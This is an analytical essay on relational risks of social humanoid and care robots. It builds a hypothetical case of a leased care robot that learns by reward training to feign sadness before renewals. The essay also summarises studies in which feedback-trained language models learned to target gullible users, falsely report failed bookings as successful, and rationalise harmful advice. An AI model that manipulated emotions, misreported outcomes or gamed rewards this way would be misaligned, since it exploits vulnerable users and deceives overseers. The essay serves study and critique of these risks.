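# Relational risks of social humanoid robots, and the problem of care robots that manipulate emotions

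## Social humanoids, care robots and what relational risk means

A social robot is a machine that people can interact with much as they do with one another. It can answer questions, turn its head towards a face and react to touch. Engineers have built such robots since the 1990s, mostly for laboratories, schools and hospitals. In the 2020s, large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, enabled robots to converse fluently, and several companies began to take orders for humanoids, robots with a human shape, that would do housework and keep their owners company. Some of the people who may live with these machines are old, ill or alone, and some will grow fond of them. Relational risk is the risk of harm arising from such a bond, rather than from a robot falling on someone or leaking their data. Some writers on robot ethics expect humanoids in social roles to pose more relational risk than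 other robots.

### The machines

A social robot can have any shape under the usual definition. Nyholm (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, requires only that its designers intend it to interact with people in interpersonal ways. One example he gives is Paro, a robot baby seal whose responses some people find soothing. A Roomba vacuum cleaner is also a robot, since it senses a room and moves through it, but it isn't a social robot because its designers didn't intend it to interact with people in this way.

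"Humanoid" has a loose definition and a strict one. Nyholm counts any robot whose makers want it to look and behave like a human being, including stylised ones such as Pepper, a white plastic figure with large eyes. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Factors*, require a torso, a head that carries sensors, two arms that can work together, hands that can turn an object within their grip, and two legs that walk. People must also be able to read the robot's posture, gaze and manner of approach, but its face need not be realistic. Pepper rolls on a wheeled base, so it does not meet their full definition. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* describes another robot that does not meet it, a receptionist at the Brooklyn company Reflex. It is two metres tall, with pincers for hands and a pedestal instead of legs, but the newspaper still calls it a humanoid. The loose definition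 seems better for relational risk, since a bond presumably depends more on a head and a voice than on legs.

A general-purpose humanoid is a robot with a roughly human body that its maker sells or develops for many tasks in places built for people. The best-known example meant for the home is NEO, which the American company 1X (2026) calls a "general-purpose home robot". Foundation models make such robots plausible. Developers train these large AI models on broad data and then adapt them to many jobs, so a robot no longer needs a separate program for each chore.

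A care robot is any robot that helps or accompanies people who need support, especially older people. The category is defined by how a robot is used, so Paro is also a care robot, because care homes use it with residents who have dementia.

The categories overlap only in part. Paro is social and works in care, but it does not look like a person. Other robots are humanoid but not meant for companionship. At a mail centre in Hangzhou, according to Global Times' *Largest embodied AI robot cluster enters mass parcel-feeding duty at postal hub*, 45 humanoids from the Beijing firm Robotera pick up small parcels, flip them, scan them and place them on a feed line. Robotera claims that each handles more than 1,500 parcels an hour. Such a machine differs from a social one partly in its software and where it is used, and both can change. Liu and colleagues describe general-purpose humanoids as base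 platforms that a company could customise for manufacturing, caregiving or education.

### Harm that comes through a bond

The bond starts with anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human feelings, intentions or understanding to things that may have none. A child anthropomorphizes her teddy bear when she says it is sad. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, distinguish this perception in the person from humanlikeness, which is a property of the machine. A designer controls only humanlikeness, and people name their robot vacuum cleaners, for example, without any encouragement from the manufacturer.

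Several harms can follow, and some can occur without anyone acting badly. Manipulation, defined later, is the one that most resembles wrongdoing. A person can become dependent, relying on the robot for company or decisions until they manage worse without it. Nyholm reports the philosopher John Danaher's worry that people with robot companions may go out and act in the world less, and become passive recipients of what the technology provides. A robot may also displace human contact if a family visits less or a care home cuts staff because the robot is there. Losing that contact could harm older people's health, since human contact helps to reduce stress and prevent cognitive decline.

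Nyholm illustrates misplaced trust with an example adapted from the computer scientist Yorick Wilks. A company presents its care robot as able to look after an old woman's well-being, including by advising her on what to wear. One day the advice is wrong for the weather and she falls ill. When her family complains, the company points to small print under which customers use the robot at their own risk. She trusted the robot as she would a human carer, but nobody takes responsibility for its advice.

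Over-disclosure means telling a machine what one would not tell the company that runs it. Babel and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the concerns researchers have raised about chatbots that pose as companions. Another risk is grief when the robot breaks or the service ends. Owners of robot dogs have mourned them, and people whose robot depends on a subscription can also lose it if they stop paying.

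Relational risks do not follow the scale by which people usually rank robots. *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* (Ingold, 2026) proposes four tiers of regulation based on physical capability and autonomy. Smart speakers are in the lowest tier. Humanoids in care settings are in the highest, because they work close to vulnerable people and make decisions on which lives depend. This order makes sense for physical injuries and missed emergencies, but emotional bonds do not require physical capability, so a lonely person could become dependent even on a talking device in the lowest tier. Ranking robots by physical capability also leaves open whether a humanoid body strengthens the bond, and by how much.

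### Persuasion, deception and emotional manipulation

A care robot can influence its owner without harming them. It can do this through persuasion, which gives a person reasons to weigh. For example, a robot might remind a man that he skipped his blood-pressure tablets yesterday and repeat what his doctor told him about strokes, while leaving him free to refuse.

Babel and colleagues define deception as a deliberate act to change someone's beliefs towards something the deceiver knows to be untrue, whether by hiding the truth or by showing something false. If a woman with dementia is searching the corridor for her husband, who died years ago, and a robot tells her that he will be home later, the robot is lying. The lie may still be meant to calm her, and some carers would defend it.

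A robot emotionally manipulates a person when it induces an emotion that steers their choice, bypassing or exploiting their judgement, for an end that is not their own. A care robot would be doing this if it sighed and turned away whenever its owner put on her coat for the lunch club, and did so because its maker rewards hours of use. Manipulation often involves deception (the sigh suggests a hurt that may not exist), but it doesn't have to. A robot that tells a widow, just as she is about to cancel, that her late husband chose its voice may be telling the truth, but it is still using her grief to keep her as a customer.

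### A hypothetical case

Suppose an 82-year-old woman leases a care robot by the month. It reminds her to take her tablets, fetches things and chats with her over breakfast. The lease ends on a fixed date unless she renews it. The company regularly retrains the robot's software on data from all its customers, partly to increase the share who renew. After many updates, the robot has learned to lower its head and speak more slowly in the weeks before the lease ends, and to say that it will miss their breakfasts. Customers who see this renew more often. No engineer told the robot to act sad, and it need not feel sad to do so. There is no documented case of a care robot learning to do this.

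On the definitions above, the display is emotional manipulation because it works by inducing an emotion and serves the company's revenue. It is less clearly deception, because Babel and colleagues define deception as deliberate and nobody in this company decided to deceive anyone. Babel and colleagues also want to count unintentional humanlike design as deceptive, which would include this case but fits awkwardly with their own definition.

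Their framework grades machines by what they claim about themselves. A level 0 robot makes no humanlike claim. A level 1 robot has humanlike features but keeps reminding people that it is a machine, and a level 2 robot talks as if it had aims of its own. A level 3 robot claims feelings or a lasting self, as in their example, "I love our chats". A robot that says it will miss someone's breakfasts is at level 3, which they would allow only in rare cases of absolute necessity, where life is at stake. The lowered head is harder to place, but it looks more like level 2 because it hints at a feeling without claiming one. At that level they accept a strong reason, such as better learning or healthier habits. Selling another six months of service would fail both tests. The framework is a preliminary draft, and its thresholds are proposals about what should be permissible that were not derived from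 measured harm.

### What companies sell in late 2026

Companies already advertise something comparable to most parts of the case, apart from the learned sadness, but very little of it has reached homes. Manufacturers shipped nearly 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to figures from the consultancy IDC in Exame's *A China criou um robô de 4 metros que levanta meia tonelada* (2026). Of these, 69% went to research and education, shows and exhibitions, or government centres that collect training data. That left fewer than 8,000 for all other uses, including factories and warehouses. About 78% of the total stayed in China.

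Private customers can now buy a humanoid robot or, in San Francisco, hire one by the hour. Ingold reported in March 2026 that the Chinese company Unitree was selling its R1 for $4,900, with delivery in weeks. Tau Robotics began sending humanoids to clean San Francisco homes in the summer of 2026, at first for $30 an hour per robot. It had cleaned more than 50 homes by the time of the reports collected in Kurir's *Počelo je, snimci obilaze svet*. Remote workers in virtual-reality headsets do most of the steering. One customer, who watched a robot use a toilet brush on a single visit, found its clumsiness almost endearing and compared it to a child learning a task, although a remote worker largely controlled it.

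NEO comes closer to the hypothetical case because it would stay in the customer's home. 1X opened orders on 28 October 2025, charging $20,000 to buy one with priority delivery in 2026, or $499 a month for a subscription that ships later (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025, *NEO Home Robot*). The subscription carries a six-month commitment (Merritt, 2025, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*), so a renter does have to decide at a set date whether to renew. About 40 months of fees equal the purchase price, and each renewal is worth a good deal to the company. A customer who buys the robot outright owes no subscription (SlashGear, *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*), so the commercial motive in the hypothetical case mostly disappears for that customer.

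1X describes NEO first as a housekeeper, but the robot has much of what a companion needs. It has a built-in language model, can tell when someone is addressing it, remembers earlier conversations and adapts its answers over time. 1X has so far raised elder care only as a long-term idea, according to eWeek's *1X Opens US Factory, Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in First Year*.

Announcements about NEO have run well ahead of deliveries. 1X says it sold out its first year's production, more than 10,000 units, in five days. But a refundable $200 deposit is enough to reserve one, so the number is a better measure of interest than of sales. The company's factory in Hayward, California, started full-scale production in April 2026. In *NEO Factory* (2026), 1X told customers that the first robots were going to its own staff for testing, and that some buyers would receive theirs in 2026 while others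 would wait longer. In the autumn, Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* still described the household deliveries as company plans. By mid-November, neither 1X nor the press appears to have reported a NEO in a paying customer's home. Buyers outside the United States will wait until 2027 at the earliest.

1X employees will also operate the first owners' robots remotely for some chores. When the Wall Street Journal tested NEO in October 2025, a person in a headset controlled it for every task. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* explains that when the robot does not know a chore, the owner books a session with an employee in the United States and approves the connection by voice or by phone. The light rings in place of the robot's ears change colour while the employee is connected. The company promises to blur people in the picture and to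 keep the robot out of rooms that the owner marks as forbidden, but blurring people does not hide other private things, such as letters on a table. Each session also helps to train the AI model. The chief executive, Bernt Børnich, describes a kind of social contract in which early buyers supply data from their homes, but the company says that the robot works without this data.

Robots' autonomy is improving, though from a low base. Figure, a Californian rival that began testing its robots in homes in late 2025, published results in September 2026 from 30 homes that were new to its robots. The robots completed 56% of trials of whole tasks, such as making a bed or folding towels, compared with 9% for a model without the company's dataset of human behaviour. Robots are better at conversation than at housework, and people can become attached to a robot that does housework badly.

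Realbotix's humanoids may be the closest product to the hypothetical case, though they do hardly any chores. The company takes $199 deposits on the robots, which it sells for "companionship, education, and wellness". They have silicone skin and facial expressions that the company calls empathetic, and an optional vision system tracks the owner's gaze and recognises emotional cues. A desktop bust costs $11,950 and a full body $59,950. Unlike NEO, the robot requires a monthly subscription, starting at $19.99, even after purchase, so every owner is a subscriber who could cancel. The company plans a first run of 225 busts and 25 full bodies, for delivery in the second half of 2027.

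## The arguments that social humanoids carry the highest relational risk

"Highest relational risk" can mean the most total harm or the most risk to each person who lives with the machine. Humanoids are very unlikely to cause the most total harm today, because few have reached homes, whereas anyone with a phone can talk to a chatbot. It is more plausible that they pose the most risk to each person who lives with one.

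Even then, the case for it rests on the features of humanoids. A humanoid looks human, shares a room with its owner, may have a caring role, does many jobs, remembers, is always there and is controlled by a distant company. Each feature could strengthen a bond or make it easier to exploit. These effects would be hard to measure well, because a bond can take months to form and most studies of human-robot interaction cover brief encounters with a narrow task, according to Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Personalisation*. They add that researchers in the field may investigate benefits more often than risks. Their paper came from workshops where sixteen experts, in fields from robotics to law, debated the risks of robots that adapt to their users. It sorts those risks by the length and scope of an interaction, rather than by type of robot.

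### Human form

People usually learn to trust a machine by using it. *Responsible Humanoids* (Lemaignan, Moon and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often trust a humanoid before anyone has shown that it is reliable, because they interpret its gaze, tone and gestures with the same mental shortcuts they use on each other. If it looks at them and nods, they respond as they would to an attentive person, and trust becomes an automatic emotional reaction instead of a judgement about performance. According to the paper, this can lead to overreliance, emotional dependency and even manipulation. The paper is a call for caution from within the profession (its first author works at the robot company PAL Robotics) and reports no experiment.

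Human form also suggests abilities the machine lacks. Lemaignan and colleagues describe humanoids' present abilities as narrow and brittle. An owner whose robot asks kindly about her bad hip might assume it would also notice if she fell, but detecting a fall is a separate ability.

One psychological explanation for the automatic reaction is that people know more about people than about anything else, so they use that knowledge to interpret whatever resembles a person. A slight resemblance can be enough. *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024), a review by Google DeepMind researchers, adds that loneliness strengthens the tendency. In one experiment it cites, people whom researchers had made more aware of their loneliness saw vaguely humanoid robots as markedly more human-like. If so, the customers most likely to want a companion robot are also among the most likely to see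 it as human-like.

But people become attached to machines that look nothing like them. Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, cite attachments to robot vacuum cleaners and remote-controlled bomb disposal robots. They expect attachment to be even more likely with cute humanoids, but also with furry robot pets. Andriella and colleagues mention a care-home resident who refused to sleep without Paro. Even a plain cylinder with a voice can be enough, since Akbulut and colleagues report that some users who felt close to their voice assistants were reluctant to replace them with equally capable ones.

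Robots that look almost human can also provoke strong aversion, an effect known as the uncanny valley. In healthcare, a human-like robot can make patients feel ashamed and less willing to share important information. A man who won't tell such a robot about his incontinence is at less risk of over-disclosure, but he may get worse care. Human form probably speeds up trust in many people, but attachment does not depend on it, so the claim that humanoids carry the highest risk needs other support.

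### A body in the home

Andriella and colleagues give two reasons why a body might increase a robot's influence. Its behaviour is harder to overlook or walk away from, and people are more inclined to read that behaviour as intentional or caring. In the hypothetical case, the 82-year-old woman could delete a message from an app saying it will miss her, but she may find it harder to ignore the robot lowering its head in her kitchen while she is eating. How much difference a body makes is uncertain, and experiments on whether it increases trust have had mixed results.

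A body also lets the robot change what its owner does for herself. If it brings her tea every morning before she gets up, she may stop making tea, and after a year she may doubt that she can manage the kettle. Someone who trusts a robot carer too much gets bad information, as she would from a chatbot, and also lets the robot act on her surroundings. This argument makes humanoids riskier than robot pets, which do no chores. Touch could make a robot pet such as Paro riskier than a humanoid, because it has fur and people can stroke and hold it.

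A robot that is constantly present collects more information about people. They may gradually become less guarded with a machine that is around during their private routines, and tell it more. Lemaignan and colleagues point out that a humanoid's cameras and microphones are part of a familiar human-like form, so it is also collecting data when it makes eye contact. Its owner cannot talk to it without being recorded. Visitors have even less choice, and because the robot moves around, they will find it harder to predict what it can see than with a fixed device. However, people take their phones to the shops and the doctor, so a chatbot can be present for more of their day than a robot that stays at home.

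### Care, many jobs and memory

Andriella and colleagues argue that when a robot acts as a carer or therapist, users may treat its recommendations as professional judgement, even though an algorithm produced them. People would then question the robot least where it has most influence and where they are most vulnerable. Andriella and colleagues acknowledge that chatbots take on similar roles, but expect a robot's body to add authority. However, Lemaignan and colleagues note that some older people who live alone find certain robot companions infantilising and undignified, and these people seem unlikely to form much of a bond with one.

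*In the hands of machines?* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006), an early critique of robots in aged care, predicted that even robots that only did chores would leave older people with less human contact, because a sector under pressure to save money would use them to replace staff. Isolated residents may look forward to talking with the cleaner, and a robot cleaner takes that conversation away. Sharkey and Sharkey see a similar risk of reduced human contact when families believe that a robot is meeting a relative's need for company. The argument about staff applies more to a capable humanoid than to Paro or a chatbot, because it depends on robots being able to do staff's work.

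The owner of a general-purpose robot depends on one machine for many things. If the woman in the hypothetical case ends her lease, she loses her tablet reminders, her help with fetching and her breakfast conversation on the same day. Leaving would be hard even if the robot never looked sad. Andriella and colleagues warn that people who rely on a robot's decisions may also lose confidence abruptly when it is taken away. But simpler devices can do some of these jobs separately. Sparrow and Sparrow pointed out in 2006 that alert pendants, walking frames and powered wheelchairs already existed. A customer who bought a pendant from one company and a talking companion from another could cancel either and keep the other.

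Memory would allow a company to tailor the robot's pressure to each customer. Andriella and colleagues distinguish personalisation, in which a robot builds a model of one individual, from adaptation, in which it responds to its surroundings or to patterns in a whole population. As described so far, the robot in the hypothetical case only adapts, lowering its head because this works on customers in general. A personalised version might learn that one customer gives in to silence and another to a mention of her late husband. Each response would supply more data, and the company might not notice a problem in its own metrics, because engagement would rise as the manipulation succeeded.

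Months of contact allow a robot to build a deeper model of a person, and conversation on any subject allows a broader one. A home humanoid would have both, although Andriella and colleagues caution that a model covering so much of a person's life is also less reliable. Chatbots can also have both. A home robot might also record how its owner walks, when she sleeps and who visits, but it does not need a human shape to do so.

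### The company behind the robot

Lemaignan and colleagues write that a humanoid that appears to care may encourage uncritical attachment while distant manufacturers or service providers control its objectives and data. According to Sharkey and Sharkey, the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz warned in 2011 that people could form one-way emotional bonds with robots they trust, and that a company could use those bonds to sell its products. The robot has no attachment to its owner that might restrain it. A friend who exploited the owner would risk losing the friendship, whereas the company risks losing a customer, and the robot's display of sadness makes that loss less likely.

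Sharkey and Sharkey contrast connected toys with teddy bears. A child may love a bear just as much, but nobody can use the bear to collect her secrets or influence what she buys. So company control can make a bond more dangerous without making it stronger. This risk applies to companion chatbots as much as to humanoids, and a humanoid that ran without an internet connection or subscription would largely avoid it.

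Typical products compare roughly as follows, with exceptions in every column.

| | Chatbot | Robot pet | Tabletop companion | General-purpose humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human form | None, or an image on a screen | Animal form | Usually abstract | Yes |
| Body | None | Small and soft, or dog-like | Small and mostly fixed | Large and mobile |
| Usual role | Assistant, adviser or friend | Pet | Companion | Housekeeper, perhaps carer |
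| Range of help | Any topic, no physical tasks | Comfort and play | Conversation and reminders | Conversation and, in principle, housework |
| Memory of the owner | Often detailed | Little in simple models | Often some | Potentially detailed |
| Presence | Wherever the phone is | Within reach | One room | Throughout the home |
| Company control after sale | Strong | Varies | Usually strong | Usually strong |

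The humanoid has some form of every feature, but chatbots also have memory, broad conversation and company control. Whether the humanoid carries the highest risk therefore depends on how much its human form, mobile body and physical help add. Counting features cannot settle this, because Paro has few of them and one resident still could not sleep without it. It seems plausible that a capable humanoid would carry the most risk for an isolated person who relied on it for most of her care. The claim is much weaker for the humanoids on sale in 2026, since many are clumsy and few people rely on them for anything.

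Robots' clumsiness may protect people only temporarily, though. In 2006 Sparrow and Sparrow thought it "exceedingly unlikely" that robots would play a significant part as servants in aged care in the near to medium term, partly because robots could not reliably find their way around a house. Their forecast has held for twenty years, but Figure's recent home trials show that robots are getting better at housework. *Robots in aged care*, a later paper, concedes that progress may overtake any particular pessimistic estimate. In *Artefacts of Change*, Friedman (2025) argues for studying humanoids now, while they are still rudimentary, because the effects of a technology are hard for a society to undo once it is entrenched. She argues that relating to a machine as if it were human could also change how people relate to each other and to themselves.

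### Whether a pretended feeling is a deception

Philosophers of robotics have argued for two decades about machines that appear to feel. In 2002, Robert Sparrow argued that an imaginary relationship with a robot involves self-deception and violates a duty to see the world as it is. On this view, the sad display would be wrong even if it made the owner happy and she lost nothing by it. Sparrow and Sparrow later held that it is unethical, as well as misguided, to try to substitute "robot simulacra for genuine social interaction".

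Some people with dementia believe that a therapy doll is a real baby, try to feed it and offer it their own bed. Sharkey and Sharkey count this as deception even though the makers designed the doll as a toy, because they think deception can occur without intent. They compare the doll to the viceroy butterfly, which birds avoid because they mistake it for an inedible species with the same markings. They judge whether a deception is wrong by its likely effects on individuals and society, so a doll or a robot seal that relieves distress may be acceptable. *Social robot deception and the culture of trust* (2021) also starts from the effects on the person deceived, and calls for more attention to long-term consequences.

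Tom Sorell and Heather Draper set a higher bar, as Sharkey and Sharkey report. They think a robot's design deceives only if it is intended to mislead people into believing that the robot is a real human or animal, and that the deception is wrong only if the deceiver wants to manipulate someone for their own benefit. The hypothetical robot would pass both tests at first, because its owner knows that it is a machine and nobody at the company planned the display. If an engineer then notices why renewals have risen and leaves the software alone, the company is knowingly profiting from the display, and the second test becomes harder to pass. But the company would still not be deceiving her under Sorell and Draper's definition, since she has never taken the robot for a person. Their definition seems too narrow, because a false belief that the robot will miss her could influence her decision just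 as much.

Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, compares such illusions to stage magic. Users and designers create the performance together, and an audience can enjoy a trick while knowing that it is one. Sharkey and Sharkey reply that this suits people who know something about robots better than young children or older people with cognitive limitations. The robot also performs just before its owner decides whether to pay again, whereas a magician's audience has usually paid before the trick begins.

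The comfort an illusion may bring is a weak defence of a robot that appears sad. Paro's apparent affection may soothe a resident, but a robot's apparent sadness influences its owner by making her feel sorry or guilty. She might enjoy feeling missed, but that pleasure would have to outweigh the guilt and the cost of a lease she might otherwise have ended.

### Which kind of deception feigned sadness is

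Danaher's *Robot Betrayal* offers the most detailed way to classify the case. On his definition, a robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that violates people's normal expectations of that signal and serves an ulterior end. The signal can be speech, behaviour or appearance. The end can be the robot's or a third party's, such as its manufacturer's, and nobody has to consciously intend the deception.

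Danaher then distinguishes three kinds of deception by what the robot's signal is about. External state deception concerns the world outside the robot, as it would if a care robot falsely told its owner that the council had stopped offering home help. Superficial state deception suggests that the robot has a capacity or inner state that it lacks. Hidden state deception conceals a capacity or inner state that the robot does have. In an example he takes from Kaminsky and colleagues, a robot turns its eyes away from someone while a concealed camera keeps recording.

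Feigned sadness looks like superficial state deception, since the robot signals a feeling that it presumably does not have. Danaher denies that such signals are usually deceptive. He defends ethical behaviourism, the view that outward behaviour is enough to settle how we should treat another being. Nobody can look inside a partner's mind to check that their love is real, so we go by what they do. Danaher sees no reason to apply a different standard to robots because they lack biological tissue or a brain. His claim is about evidence, and he takes no position on what feelings ultimately are. The psychologist Sherry Turkle holds the opposite view, that simulated feeling is never feeling.

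The hypothetical case gives a reason to doubt ethical behaviourism. Behaviour is good evidence of sadness when sadness best explains it. But the robot's lowered head has a rival explanation, because its training favoured whatever raised renewals, and lowering its head did so. The company can check this in its own records even if nobody can inspect the robot for feelings.

Danaher's own conditions also count against the robot. He requires the behaviour to be rich and consistent, so painted eyes do not show that a robot can see. The hypothetical robot looks sad in the weeks before the lease ends. If it stays cheerful when its user goes into hospital for a fortnight, its sadness is inconsistent, and Danaher could call it false without looking for an inner state. But the user may need several renewals to spot the pattern, and she cannot compare her robot with other customers'. Consistency is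 also a poor safeguard because a company could make the robot look sad at every parting, which would bring it closer to passing Danaher's test and put more pressure on the user.

Every deception serves an ulterior end on Danaher's definition, so a hidden profit motive alone does not turn one kind of deception into another. This case is also hidden state deception because the robot has learned to produce the display when a renewal is near, and its talk about breakfasts draws its owner's attention away from that function. The company's wish for revenue is not a state of the robot, but the learned tendency is, because it is in the robot's software. Danaher recommends asking whose motives a robot's signals really serve, which in this case are the company's. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which Roxane falls in love with one man because of letters that another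 man wrote.

Danaher regards hidden state deception as the most serious kind because it can amount to betrayal. He borrows the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin relations, such as a purchase, and thick ones, such as friendship, which rest on shared history and carry duties of loyalty. Danaher argues that companies that market robots as companions and carers should not escape those duties by pointing out that the companion is a machine. The manufacturer cannot claim the robot's loyalty either, because the robot's shared history is with its owner.

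Critics who think a robot cannot be a friend will reply that there is no friendship to betray. Danaher admits that his argument fails if every bond with a robot is fake. As a fallback, he mentions fiduciary duties, the legal duties of loyalty that lawyers owe their clients, although these currently cover few relationships. Sharkey and Sharkey's approach does not depend on a theory of friendship. They would ask how the display is likely to affect people like the woman in this case, and guilt followed by another six months of fees would count against the display.

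Disclosure would remove only part of the problem. Suppose the lease stated that the robot shows sadness before renewals to persuade customers to stay. The company would no longer be hiding the purpose from anyone who read and understood it. But people attribute feelings to machines largely involuntarily, as Akbulut and colleagues explain, and the woman might still feel guilty when the robot lowered its head. If that guilt led her to renew against her better judgement, the robot would still have manipulated her.

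## How a care robot could learn to feign sadness

The robot in the hypothetical case could learn to display sadness through reinforcement learning, a common training method, if the company scores its robots by what customers do afterwards. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different behaviours and receives a numerical reward for each. An algorithm then adjusts the system so that behaviours with higher rewards become more frequent.

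### From a chance display to a habit

The process starts with variation, because a language model chooses its words partly at random and can respond to the same remark in several ways. Suppose the 82-year-old woman in the hypothetical case mentions at breakfast that her lease ends next month. Her robot might confirm the date or offer to help with the form. Once in several hundred such conversations, a robot in the fleet might lower its head and say it will miss their breakfasts.

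The company logs what each robot says and does, and later adds whether the customer renewed. Its engineers turn that outcome into a reward, perhaps 1 for a renewal and 0 for a cancellation. The reward doesn't depend on why a customer renewed, so one who felt guilty counts as much as one who was pleased with the service.

The company then uses these rewards to update the software. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this step for ChatGPT. OpenAI rates the model's responses using several reward signals, then updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. A robot would learn very little from a single renewal, because that decision also depends on the price, the customer's health and what her children think. But if the company pools data from thousands of homes, these influences roughly cancel out, and even a small effect of the sad display can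 be detected. The company sends the new version to every robot, so the woman might see a display that her own robot had never tried, because it had worked on other people.

The new version looks sad more often, which gives the company more data on sadness. Some robots will happen to pause for longer or speak more softly, and the next update will favour whichever variant preceded more renewals. After many rounds, the fleet could be feigning sadness skilfully, even though no engineer programmed the behaviour or even saw it.

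Timing and personalisation depend on what information the software has. A robot needs access to the renewal date, or a customer who mentions it, to look sad only in the last weeks of a lease. It needs data that distinguishes between customers, such as how often the doorbell rings or how long they talk in the evening, to look sad only with certain ones. The algorithm only has to find a pattern that separates people who respond to the display from people who don't, so nobody has to label these customers lonely.

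### Scripted and imitated sadness

More simply, a programmer could also make a robot look sad by writing a rule that lowers its head 30 days before the lease ends. That rule would be in the code, and there would probably be a record of who approved it.

The robot could instead be imitating people. A language model's training data includes many examples of friends, lovers and relatives pleading with each other, so a robot might plead on its first day, before the company had trained it on any customer's decision. Users in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reported that their AI companions spoke of needing them, but such words would sound the same whether they came from imitation or from training for engagement.

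A company could distinguish imitated pleading from a display learned through training on renewals by comparing stored versions of its software. Imitated pleading should be about as common in the first version as in the tenth, whereas a learned display should become more common as training proceeds. A customer cannot make this comparison because she has only the current version.

Imitation also makes learning easier. A robot that had to discover how to look sad through random movements of its neck might never do so. A language model can already produce the things people say when they are sad, so training only has to make it say them more often.

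### Social reward hacking

Reward hacking is when an AI scores well on its reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the people who set it. A standard example is a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more mess to clean up. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to relationships. In social reward hacking, as the paper calls it, an AI uses social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in ways that earn it short-term rewards, such as longer conversations, more disclosure or better ratings, at the expense of the user's long-term psychological well-being. The paper includes emotional tactics that stop a user from ending the relationship, so the robot's sadness before a renewal fits the description well.

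The care robot brings in the renewals its company wants, unlike the cleaning robot, which breaks vases when its owner wants a tidy room. The definition still covers this case because its standard is the user's well-being. Kirk and colleagues think social reward hacking may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, since people can recognise an outside attacker and defend themselves.

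### An invented example with 1,000 customers

Whether training favours the sad display can depend on whether the robots adapt their behaviour to each customer. In an example with invented numbers, a company has 1,000 customers, 100 of whom are isolated. When the robots behave neutrally, 80% of customers in both groups renew. The sad display raises renewals among isolated customers to 95%, because some of them feel sorry for the robot, but lowers renewals among the other 900 to 78%, because some find it irritating.

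| Robots' behaviour | Isolated customers who renew (of 100) | Other customers who renew (of 900) | Total renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral with everyone | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Sad with everyone | 95 | 702 | 797 |
| Sad with isolated customers only | 95 | 720 | 815 |

If the software has to treat all customers alike, training will drop the display, because showing it to everyone loses three renewals. But if it can use information about each customer, training will keep the display for isolated customers and gain 15 renewals. Personalisation therefore directs the tactic at the people most vulnerable to it, while the customers who would have disliked it, and might have complained, never see it.

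All 100 isolated customers see the display, although 80 of them would have renewed anyway. At NEO's subscription price, 15 extra six-month renewals would be worth about $45,000. A manager who watched only total renewals might not notice the increase, since it is less than 2% and chance alone would often move the total by a dozen or so.

With a different mix of customers, the display could spread even without personalisation. If *p* is the share of isolated customers, showing the display to everyone raises renewals when 15*p* > 2(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 2/17 (about 12%). A company that leases care robots mainly to older people who live alone could easily exceed that share.

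The example assumes that isolated people respond most strongly to a robot's display of sadness. If they found it irritating instead, the same training would teach the robot to direct the display at other people.

### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment closest to this example. The researchers trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. In each round, they collected conversations, picked out those with especially good or bad ratings, and trained the model to produce more like the good ones and fewer like the bad ones. They then repeated the process with the new version, much as the robot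 company does with its fleet.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave better ratings if it supported them, so the model learned to encourage them. In another, users asked for help with booking a trip, but the booking tool failed without showing them the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip might not be a good idea. The researchers had not set out to reward discouraging travel, but it steered users away from a request that would otherwise have ended in a bad rating.

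The researchers then made only a small share of the therapy users exploitable. These users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions implied that they were independent. Even when only 2% were exploitable, the model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. It still learned to target them when the researchers did not tell it that they were gullible. Actual training thus produced the same pattern as in the 1,000-customer example.

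Such targeting is hard to detect. The model trained with 2% exploitable users did about as well as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, probably because few test questions resemble messages from those users. The models' written reasoning was also unreliable. In a version trained with 10% exploitable users, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. A robot company that inspected its robots' reasoning might likewise find the lowered head explained as good for the user.

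The main weakness is that the researchers instructed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. They concede that this feedback does not represent real users in every setting, but consider it plausible for certain minorities of users. The results are therefore good evidence that training can find exploitable users where they exist, but they do not show how many real people are exploitable.

A lease renewal is a purchase, so sales are a closer comparison than ratings. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to write sales pitches for electronic products. Twenty simulated customers with different personas compared the pitches in pairs, and the researchers trained the models on the pitch that the majority preferred in each pair. In another version, the models also learned to predict what the customers thought of each pitch.

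After the more elaborate training, the Llama model won about 56% of contests against its untrained version. The share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, a relative increase of 14% but only about three more misleading pitches in every 1,000. El and Zou had explicitly told the models to remain truthful, but in one example a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention silicone.

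The same method had mixed results for social media posts. Disinformation nearly tripled in posts by the other model, Qwen, from 1.66% to 4.79%, but fell in Llama's from 7.78% to 5.53%. Training a model for an audience's approval seems to increase deception often, but not always.

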